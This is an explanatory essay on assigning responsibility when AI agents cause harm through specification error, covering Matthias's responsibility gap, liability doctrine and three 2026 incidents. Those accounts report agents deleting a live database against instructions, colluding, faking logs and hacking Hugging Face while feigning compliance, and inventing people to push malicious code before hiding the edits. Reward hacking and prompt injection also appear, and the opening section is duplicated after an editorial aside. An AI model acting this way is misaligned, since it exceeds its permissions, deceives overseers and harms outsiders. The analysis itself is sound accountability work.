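# Assigning responsibility when a deployed AI agent causes harm through specification error

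## How an AI agent's instructions go wrong, and why no one may seem responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, spending money or sending messages. A chatbot, by contrast, drafts an email for a person to send. Definitions vary, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) identifies the feature that matters most for responsibility: a person describes the task in ordinary language, and a language model determines during the run which actions to take, how many, and in what order. So when an agent causes harm, usually no person chose the harmful action.

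A specification error is a mismatch between what people wanted and what the agent's objective, instructions, training signal or permissions specified or allowed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group head who has an agent handle her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose its refusals gradually cut a student off from supervision. Each refusal fitted the instruction, but the group head never told the agent that a student's request for a meeting is not low priority, presumably because a human secretary would not have needed to be told.

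Specification errors are hard to catch beforehand. A software test checks what a system does against a stated requirement, so the system can pass even when the requirement permits the harm or doesn't cover the case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that only the owner of the requirement can judge it. Careless wording is not the only cause of these errors. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda for AI safety, gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because developers train it to say things users approve of.

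The same student could lose supervision in other ways. If the group head had told the agent to pass on every student's request, and a fault in the calendar software dropped them, that would be a malfunction, because the system failed to meet its specification. If she had disliked the student and told the agent to keep the student away, that would be misuse, because the agent did what she wanted. An outsider might also attack the agent by hiding text in an email that the agent then treats as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection.

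Whether a failure counts as a specification error or a malfunction can depend on whose specification is meant. Singapore AISI describes an AI system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. To a customer who had asked for working code, that looks like a malfunction. To the developer, whose scoring rewarded passed tests, it is a specification error, and the developer was best placed to correct it. Attacks can also exploit specification errors. A planted email can get an agent to forward a confidential manuscript only if the agent has permission to send attachments.

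### Who decides what

The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and so chooses the training signal, the default behaviour, the built-in safeguards and what the logs record. The deployer puts the agent to use under its own authority. It chooses the job, provides the passwords and budget, sets the permissions and appoints the supervisors. The operator gives the agent its task and supervises the run, which mostly means wording the instruction, watching the agent, and stopping it when something looks wrong. One party can hold several of these roles. A group head who installs a correspondence agent for herself is both deployer and operator, and an AI company that runs its own agent on its own computers may be all three.

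Legal texts divide the roles differently. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a "provider", roughly the developer, who places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, from a "deployer", who uses a system under its own authority. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives both definitions. But "operator" in the Act's *Article 3* covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so the term is much broader than "the person supervising a run".

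The roles tell an investigator where to look. They do not yet give an answer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live agents, found responsibility 

That draft broke off at a faulty source marker, so here is the whole section again, complete; please use this version only.

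## How an AI agent's instructions go wrong, and why no one may seem responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, spending money or sending messages. A chatbot might draft an email for a person to send, whereas an agent can send it itself. Definitions vary, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the feature that matters most for responsibility: a person describes the task in ordinary language, and a language model determines during the run which actions to take, in what order and how many. So when an agent causes harm, often no person chose the harmful action.

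A specification error is a mismatch between what people wanted and what the agent's objective, instructions, training signal or permissions specified or allowed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group head who has an agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, processing dozens of items an hour. Suppose the refusals gradually cut a student off from supervision. Each refusal fitted the instruction, but the group head never told the agent that a student asking for a meeting is not a low-priority request, presumably because a human secretary would not have needed to be told.

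These errors are hard to catch beforehand. A software test compares what a system does with a stated requirement, so if the requirement permits the harm or omits the case, the system still passes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that only the requirement's owner can judge the requirement itself. Such errors can also occur without careless wording. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda for AI safety, gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because developers train it to say things users approve of.

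The same student could lose supervision in other ways. If the group head had told the agent to pass on every student's request, and a fault in the calendar software had dropped them, that would be a malfunction, because the system would have failed to follow its specification. If she had disliked the student and told the agent to keep the student away, the agent would have done what she wanted, and that would be misuse. An outsider might also hide text in an email that the agent then treats as a command, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

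Specification errors, malfunctions and attacks can overlap in real cases. Whether a failure is a specification error or a malfunction depends on whose specification one has in mind. Singapore AISI describes an AI system that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, finding solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. This looks like a malfunction to a customer who had asked for working code, but it is a specification error by the developer, whose scoring rewarded passed tests and who was best placed to correct it. Attacks can also exploit specification errors, such as permissions an agent doesn't need. A planted email cannot make an agent attach a confidential manuscript if the agent has no permission to send attachments.

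### Who decides what

The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and so chooses the training signal, the default behaviour, the built-in safeguards and often what the logs record. The deployer puts the agent to use under its own authority. It chooses the agent's job, provides the passwords and budget, sets the permissions and appoints the supervisors. The operator gives the agent its task and supervises the run, mostly by wording the instruction, watching, and stopping the agent when something looks wrong. One party can hold several of these roles. A group head who installs a correspondence agent for herself is both deployer and operator, and an AI company that runs its own agent on its own computers may be all three.

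Legal texts divide these roles differently. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a "provider", roughly the developer, who places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, from a "deployer", who uses a system under its authority. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists the two definitions together. But "operator" in *Article 3* of the Act covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, which is much broader than the person supervising a run.

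An investigator who knows the roles knows only where to look. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live agents, concludes that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible.

### Blame, guilt and compensation

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "responsible" has several senses, and a person can be responsible in one but not another. She is morally to blame if others may fairly resent or censure her for what happened. She is criminally guilty if the state may punish her for it, and serious crimes normally require a mental element (intent, knowledge or recklessness). She has a duty to compensate if she must pay for the harm.

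Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) note in *Mind the Gaps* that most harms from autonomous systems would not be crimes even if a person had done them, because criminal law sets a higher bar for fault than civil law does. They also describe a 2018 British statute that makes insurers liable for certain crashes of automated vehicles, so that somebody pays even when nobody is to blame. Conversely, a culprit may be plainly guilty but have no money to pay compensation. A finding that nobody committed a crime therefore does not settle the victim's claim for compensation.

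Baum and colleagues add a duty to explain and justify, which they call answerability and consider weaker than blame. The group head owes the student an account of those refusals even if her instructions were reasonable and she has a good excuse. They deliberately leave open who, if anyone, must pay the student.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It refers to a harm that seems to call for blame, though no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

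1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. While the machine behaves as specified, the operator answers for the results. When it does not, the manufacturer does.
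3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use. The manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, and the operator often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast or has information that she lacks.
4. So there are harmful machine actions over which nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he expects the gap to widen as they spread. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons three years later.

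One of Matthias's invented cases is close to a specification error. Sony's robot dog AIBO could learn new movements. Matthias imagines a more advanced version that adjusts its gait to improve overall performance, finds that galloping saves battery, and runs into a small child. The old rule would hold the parents responsible, since they switched on a machine that then worked as designed. But that rule assumes they could have learned from a manual what the dog would do, and there is no such manual for a machine that works out its own gait or an agent that works out its own steps.

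Matthias located the problem in machines that keep learning while in use, whereas many current agents run on models whose training ended before release. This difference may not matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that opacity and organisational complexity can leave a harm with no culpable person even where nothing learns, as bureaucracies and corporations showed long before AI. They also observe that Matthias's gap is specifically a gap in culpability. Matthias himself does not separate moral responsibility from legal responsibility, including compensation, which makes his conclusion look broader than his premises can support.

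*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of them. Complete control is surely too demanding a standard, since no employer has complete control over an employee, and Matthias wrote only of "enough" control.

Matthias's conclusion follows only if the responsible person must have been able to foresee and control the particular act that did the harm. Legal standards of control and knowledge are the natural way to test that premise. It has some appeal, since blaming people for what they could not have foreseen does seem unfair. Matthias also rejects the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict error rates. He argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against a given error, and so does not help to assign responsibility. Yet someone who installs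 a hundred such lifts knows that about three will fall outside that range, and can decide beforehand what to do about it. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of the dangers, which shifts the question from the harmful act to the earlier decision to sell them that way.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021), who was one of the York group, accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge at the moment of harm. Her central claim is that this leaves no responsibility gap, because responsibility traces back to those who decided to delegate, both the people who used the system and those who designed and approved it for the purpose. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that the group head could have taken precautions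 earlier, when she wrote her instructions, and that this is enough to make her answerable.

These replies seem strong when a specification error causes the harm, because somebody wrote the instruction or set the permission, usually with time to think. But they don't show that this person was at fault. Some omissions would have escaped anyone's notice, and even if a theory implies that people are answerable for those, it doesn't follow that they are to blame.

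### The semantic, responsibility and liability gaps

Matthias explains why people lose control of a system, while Burton and colleagues start earlier, when the specification is written. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. They argue that this gap arises because the environment is too varied to describe in full, the system is too complex to predict, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make by judgement.

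A driving example shows why more diligence will not close the gap between what designers intend and what they can specify. A car that never crosses a solid line obeys the law, but when something blocks the lane, other drivers expect it to go round, and stopping may get it hit from behind. The instruction "Cross the line when it is sensible" states the intention well enough, but engineers cannot implement it.

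On this account, a responsibility gap opens when nobody meets the two normal conditions for moral blame. These are control, meaning that the behaviour reflects the person's intentions, and knowledge of what the behaviour is and where it is likely to lead. The semantic gap undermines both. If developers cannot put their intentions fully into the specification, behaviour that follows it may not reflect those intentions. They can also hardly foresee how the system will handle a case they never described, and they may not even have decided what it should do there. Negligent ignorance is still no excuse on this view, so a developer who never asked about blocked lanes does not escape blame because the specification omitted them.

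The liability gap arises when the normal conditions for making someone pay are absent, so the loss stays with the victim. The semantic gap is one cause. A victim who sues for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, has to show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, and often nobody foresaw the harms that arise in cases the specification doesn't describe. The other cause is that a machine is not a legal person, which would be true even if it were perfectly specified. If a hospital doctor treats a patient carelessly, the hospital must pay under the rule of vicarious liability, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a machine gives the same bad treatment, it has committed no legal wrong, so there is nothing for the hospital to be vicariously liable for.

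The size of today's liability gap is open to dispute, at least in England, whose law the York group used as its example. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored panel, has since drafted a legal statement that defines AI by its unpredictability, its opacity and the user's limited control over it, according to the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Matthias started from nearly the same premises. Yet the taskforce concluded in its finished statement that the common law is well placed to handle claims for AI harms, the Law Gazette reports, with gaps most likely where victims struggle to prove causation. Legislators can also close a liability gap by naming someone who must pay, as the 2018 statute did for automated vehicles, but they cannot make that person deserve blame.

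Engineers can narrow the semantic gap by letting the system do less. Burton and colleagues describe automated cars that keep to certain stretches of motorway and never overtake. The group head could likewise have let her agent draft refusals and sent them herself, but she would have lost much of the time she hoped to save. In any actual case, a person decided how much to delegate.

Assigning responsibility for a harm should therefore begin with what happened and who decided what, since a bad instruction, a broken tool and a planted command point to different people. The next question is whether a machine can count as a subordinate. This matters because superior responsibility is the law's most developed way of reaching people who neither did nor ordered the act. The doctrine makes commanders and civilian superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish.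 Control and reasonable steps come next, followed by knowledge, and Matthias's premise depends on these points. The objections raised in the debate on autonomous weapons come last.

If criminal responsibility of that kind fails, a prosecutor may still have a case against a company or its officers. The victim's separate claim for money can rest on carelessness or on the agent's acts or, if those fail, on rules that require no proof of carelessness. It makes sense to divide the loss among developer, deployer and operator, and to judge how much superior responsibility contributed to the answer, only once it is clear who is liable.

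## Establishing what happened and who decided what

Three incidents from 2026 can be reconstructed fairly closely because the people involved published their own accounts. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was a commercial product in ordinary use. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Later that month, a model made by Anthropic tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In both July incidents, the testers had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking.

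### The order of an investigation

An investigator should first preserve the logs of the run, every instruction the agent received, its permissions and settings, and the exact version of the model, because both repairs and agents can destroy evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the independent evaluator METR examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the log showed one command but the computer had run another. The fakes METR noticed were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased it. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had meanwhile restricted access to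 the research model behind most of the attack, so METR could not rerun it to see what it would do under slightly different instructions.

The next step is to reconstruct what the agent was asked to do and what it was rewarded for in training. Its instructions can come from the developer's standing prompt, the deployer's rules, the operator's task and even other agents. Usually only the developer holds the training records that show what was rewarded. The agent's own explanation after the event is weak evidence of either. A language model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer from the conversation, and that answer may have little to do with what produced the action.

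The investigator can then classify the failure as a specification error, a malfunction, misuse, an attack or some mixture of these, and say whose specification they mean.

The last step is to list the human decisions. The investigator works back from the harm and asks who could have changed each condition it depended on. The list should include omissions, such as leaving out an undo function or not watching a run. An entry records that someone had a choice and does not imply that they chose badly. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to examine the worst of them for the "motives" behind the behaviour and for how training and deployment gave rise to them. Anyone assigning responsibility also has to identify who could have changed each of those conditions.

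### PocketOS: a deleted database

On Friday 24 April, PocketOS was using a coding agent for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

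The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The lasting harm was therefore disruption and extensive manual repair work.

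Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both men had a reason to blame someone else, so their accounts are most credible where they agree. Nobody told the agent to delete anything. The token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, gave access to everything in its Railway account. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it, although someone deleting it from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

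Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that PocketOS could have used. He concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS missed a safer option. In both accounts, PocketOS held a token with far more power than it realised, partly because of Railway's design.

Crane's most striking evidence is what he calls the agent's confession. Asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. For the reason already given, this tells us little about why the agent acted. But the confession also quotes a rule that Crane says is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. The rule forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them.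 Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule did not cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, though whoever wrote it would surely have wanted it to.

That is a specification error, and the token is a clearer one, because it let the agent do something that nobody at PocketOS wanted it to be able to do. But the agent also seems to have been told bluntly never to guess. If so, it broke an instruction that applied, which is a malfunction from PocketOS's point of view. Deleting a volume without checking its contents is also a poor way to fix a login problem on any reading of the task. Better wording might not have prevented the deletion, but a narrower token would have, whatever the agent guessed. So the case for calling this a specification error rests mainly on the token's permissions.

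An investigator would still need to ask PocketOS which of Cursor's guardrail and human-approval features it had switched on. Crane quotes Cursor's marketing about them but doesn't say which ones his company was using. Railway changed its interface within a week. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announces the same 48-hour recovery period for deletions by command. The speed of the change suggests that an undo function had been feasible all along, but it doesn't establish whether Railway was careless to do without one.

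### Hugging Face: agents that attacked another company

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages through an internal software package server. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents got into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

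About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use only with its hacking filters on.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the tasks. METR reports that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not think this was enough, because they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

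METR's version deserves more weight on this point because it traces the attack through the agents' messages and written reasoning. However, the transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents read much of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

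The agents' purpose matters for the classification because it shows that they had registered the rule they were breaking. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail otherwise. Many put enormous effort into appearing to have complied, and their reasoning acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. It is hard to find a specification error in those instructions. The agents could leave each other messages with their ordinary permissions because the package server was never designed to keep users apart. To reach the internet, though, they exploited previously unknown flaws in the server's software, so that part was a containment failure.

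The training provides much stronger evidence of a specification error. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour, even though it wanted agents that solved problems within bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time that way, and cases of this kind also earned rewards. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

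The choice of tasks made this worse, because an agent with an impossible task could pass only by breaking the rules. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR notes that ExploitGym's creators put the share of targets that cannot be broken into by the intended route higher, at 30 to 40%. If both figures are right, some of the answers OpenAI has counted as correct must have come by unintended routes.

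METR's terms excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence about rewards comes from OpenAI. That evidence is more believable because it is an admission against OpenAI's interest, but nobody outside the company can say what else those training runs rewarded. OpenAI was developer, deployer and operator at once, so there is little doubt about which organisation was involved, though it is much less clear which people inside it made the relevant choices. Later sections discuss how much its staff knew before they restarted the tests on 7 July and what California alleges in its lawsuit over the attack.

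### The UK test: one body's model in another body's hands

To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI had seven models try to break into them over a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, so this is strictly a case of attempted harm.

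Several of AISI's own choices support calling this a specification error. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the intended scope. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as people intend. The research group head made a similar assumption about her correspondence agent. The programmer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. His view bears on whether AISI could have foreseen the attack, but an operator can foresee something without having asked for it or allowed it.

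Some of what happened looks more like a factual mistake. Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. There is stronger evidence against blaming the prompt, because AISI reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

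Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar behaviour in three separate incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured, whereas AISI had granted access on purpose. In an assessment of incidents outside the UK test, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The case that most concerned Anthropic again involved Mythos 5. If the same model behaves similarly with a different tester and prompt, AISI's prompt cannot be the whole explanation, and some of the cause probably lies in how Anthropic trained the model.

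In the UK test, Anthropic was the developer and AISI was both deployer and operator, roles that OpenAI had combined. Anthropic and AISI shared responsibility for at least one decision, because AISI could switch off the filters only as a testing partner that Anthropic trusted. AISI alone decided to allow internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is AISI's account of its own conduct, and in August it said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

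### Sorting the decisions by layer

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the making and use of a machine-learning system into five layers, by which the decisions behind a harm can be sorted. Layer 0 is the choice of objective, meaning what the system is trained to maximise or minimise. Layer 1 is training, including data selection. Layer 2 is deployment, where a company chooses the application, the standing prompt and the safeguards. Layer 3 is the user's instruction, and Layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for and correct harm. Hilbert's premise is that people make deliberate choices at every layer, so any output can be traced to somebody's intention even when nobody intended that output.

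Applied to the three incidents, the layers give the following list.

| Layer | PocketOS | Hugging Face | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1: objective and training | Anthropic trained the model | OpenAI trained the model and rewarded some out-of-bounds solutions | Anthropic trained the model |
| 2: deployment | Cursor wrote general rules; PocketOS added its own and left the token within reach | OpenAI turned off filters, gave the agents a shared server and let many run for days | AISI opened the internet and turned off filters that Anthropic let it turn off |
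| 3: instruction | PocketOS set a routine task | OpenAI set tasks, many of them apparently impossible | AISI wrote the prompt, wrongly in some runs |
| 4: supervision | PocketOS ran the agent; its approval settings are unknown | OpenAI was not yet monitoring the agents' reasoning in such runs | AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs live |
| Outside the layers | Railway issued the broad token and allowed instant deletion | ExploitGym's creators included unsolvable tasks | None reported |

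The last row is an addition. A method that follows the machine-learning pipeline can easily miss a company whose ordinary software the agent happened to reach. Railway, for example, neither built nor used the agent, yet its choices were among the most important in the PocketOS case.

For each layer, Hilbert then asks three questions. Can the conduct be attributed to this party as intentional, under some description? Did the choices at this layer cause the harm, and was harm of that kind foreseeable? What share of the responsibility should the party bear? A party bears more responsibility the more specifically it intended the output and the more it knew or should have known. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a die chooses which rolls are possible and how likely each one is, though not any particular roll, and can be held responsible for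 the known risks of that design.

The method is most useful for establishing causation, because an investigator can use it to decide what to vary. After the attack, OpenAI tested how readily a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that adding the standing prompt and tools from its public products could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is unusually direct evidence that a decision at Layer 2 mattered. It doesn't rule out Layers 0 and 1 as causes, since a model with better training might not have needed the prompt.

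Assigning responsibility correctly depends on an accurate account of what happened. Hilbert uses the Hugging Face attack as an example and describes an operator who gave a model no task except to score well on a security benchmark. On that description, much of the fault would lie in a careless instruction at Layer 3. But METR found that the instructions did restrict how the agents could succeed, which gives more reason to examine what OpenAI had rewarded in training and the impossible tasks.

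As far as the evidence shows, nobody intended the harm in any of the three incidents, so Hilbert's scale of specific intent does little to distinguish the parties. Their responsibility depends almost entirely on what each should have foreseen, which the layers do not settle. Hilbert names four remaining gaps: some harms surface only after deployment, lawsuits are slow, responsibility is hard to divide among many contributors, and fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model. The last two are obvious in the UK test. Nobody outside Anthropic can show which training decision, if any, led Mythos 5 to invent people.

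### Drawing the connections as a graph

The layers run from the developer down to the user and don't cover instructions that one agent gives another. At OpenAI, such instructions were widespread. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided and passed on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents to use.

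The Operational Agency Graph is better suited to this. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose it as a tool for courts to use after a harm. It maps the causal interactions among people, organisations and AI systems, so that a court can trace and apportion culpability among developers, fine-tuners (who adapt an existing model), deployers and users. Their opening example is a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others to collect material, and these copy large amounts of copyrighted text. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, the agents cannot be sued, and the developer can reply that it sold a general-purpose tool. A graph would show all of these links together.

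The graph also records three observable features of each AI system. Its goal-directedness stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safety architecture stands in for the standard of care. Mukherjee and Chang treat the system's behaviour as evidence of the human choices that shaped it, because that behaviour results from processes that people optimised. They do not claim that the system itself is culpable.

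The quality of that evidence varies greatly from case to case. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents pursued a passing score with great persistence, and OpenAI's training records show rewards for similar conduct, so investigators can use documents to trace the agents' apparent goal to decisions by OpenAI's staff. In the PocketOS case, the agent apparently predicted, wrongly, that only the staging environment would be affected. That prediction is almost no evidence of what anyone at Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS foresaw. Safety architecture is the most dependable of the three features, because people designed it and an investigator can inspect it directly.

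Someone still has to judge how much each connection in the graph counts. The users who left Hugging Face credentials exposed and the staff who chose what to reward both contributed to the attack, but the graph shows their contributions with identical lines. It also omits any connections missing from the logs. For a case like PocketOS, with one agent and one command, a plain list of decisions works just as well.

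## Deciding whether a machine can count as a subordinate

The decisions behind a harm include many failures to act. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, commanders and civilian superiors can be criminally liable for such failures. If an AI agent could count as a subordinate, the doctrine might apply to people who supervised it badly, even though none of them chose the harmful act.

Most of the writing on this question concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Suppose a colonel releases a cyber weapon with orders to disable every network that carries enemy military traffic. A civilian hospital treating wounded soldiers sends their records to the army, so the weapon disables the hospital's network and patients die. The weapon followed its instructions, and the colonel had never thought about hospitals.

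### From Yamashita to Article 28

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines, where his troops committed mass atrocities near the end of the Second World War. A US military commission tried and convicted him in Manila in late 1945, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani calls the trial a turning point because the commission held a general liable for what he had failed to prevent as well as for what he had ordered.

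States put command responsibility into a treaty in 1977, in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. As Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, states answer for breaches of the Protocol's duties, whereas criminal courts try individuals. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (1993) and Rwanda (1994) had the doctrine in their statutes and developed most of its detail. The 1998 Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court (ICC), includes it in Article 28, with separate rules for military commanders and civilian superiors. Article 28 also requires that the crimes occurred "as a result" of the superior's failure to exercise proper control, a causal link that the two earlier tribunals did not require.

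A prosecutor has to establish four things under any of these texts:

1. **A superior-subordinate relationship.** The superior had effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinates' crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.
2. **Knowledge.** The superior knew of the crimes or had constructive knowledge of them, by a standard that varies between courts.
3. **A failure to act.** The superior did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them.
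4. **An underlying crime.** The subordinates committed a crime or were about to commit one.

If a lieutenant had deliberately attacked the hospital, the colonel's trial would depend mostly on what the colonel knew and what he did about it. With the cyber weapon in the lieutenant's place, the prosecutor may never reach those questions, because it is unclear whether the weapon was the colonel's subordinate and whether there was an underlying crime.

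### What the superior is guilty of

Lawyers disagree about whether a convicted superior is guilty of the subordinate's crime or of neglecting a duty to stop it. The wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute supports the first reading, since it makes commanders responsible "for" crimes that their forces commit. According to a standard commentary cited by Spadaro, most scholars and judges read it that way.

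The Yugoslavia tribunal took the second view in its *Halilović* judgment of 2005. The judges held that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act and does not share the responsibility of the soldiers who committed the crimes. The court weighs his failure in proportion to the gravity of their crimes.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, prefer this second view, mainly because it holds people responsible for their own fault. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. Under the first view, a general who should have known that his troops were committing genocide, but didn't, is guilty of it even though he lacked that intent. A general who fails to punish a massacre afterward has neglected a duty, but that failure can't have caused the massacre. They add that Article 25 of the Rome Statute already covers people who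 take part in the crimes of others, so Article 28 would add little if it were only a further form of participation.

This disagreement affects the machine case. On the first view, the colonel can be guilty only of a crime that the weapon has committed, so if a weapon cannot commit crimes, he cannot be guilty. On the second view, he can be guilty of his own neglect, but still only if somebody under him committed a crime. The *Halilović* judges, who took the second view, said that a commander bears responsibility for his omission "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates".

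### Spadaro's two objections

Spadaro's first objection is that superiors and subordinates must both be persons. Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and other persons under a commander's control, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates". People who want to count machines as subordinates point out that a commander can direct an autonomous weapon, confine it to an area or a period, replace it or withdraw it. Spadaro answers that commanders make the same decisions about all their weapons, yet nobody suggests that the other weapons are subordinates.

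She then describes how command over soldiers works. Training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, which let them apply general rules to new situations. The threat of punishment deters some soldiers whom training does not reach. Authority passes down the ranks from one responsible person to the next, and whoever delegates it has a duty to oversee the person who receives it. None of this applies to a weapon. A lieutenant ordered to disable networks carrying military traffic would probably ask about the hospital, and the colonel could reasonably count on that.

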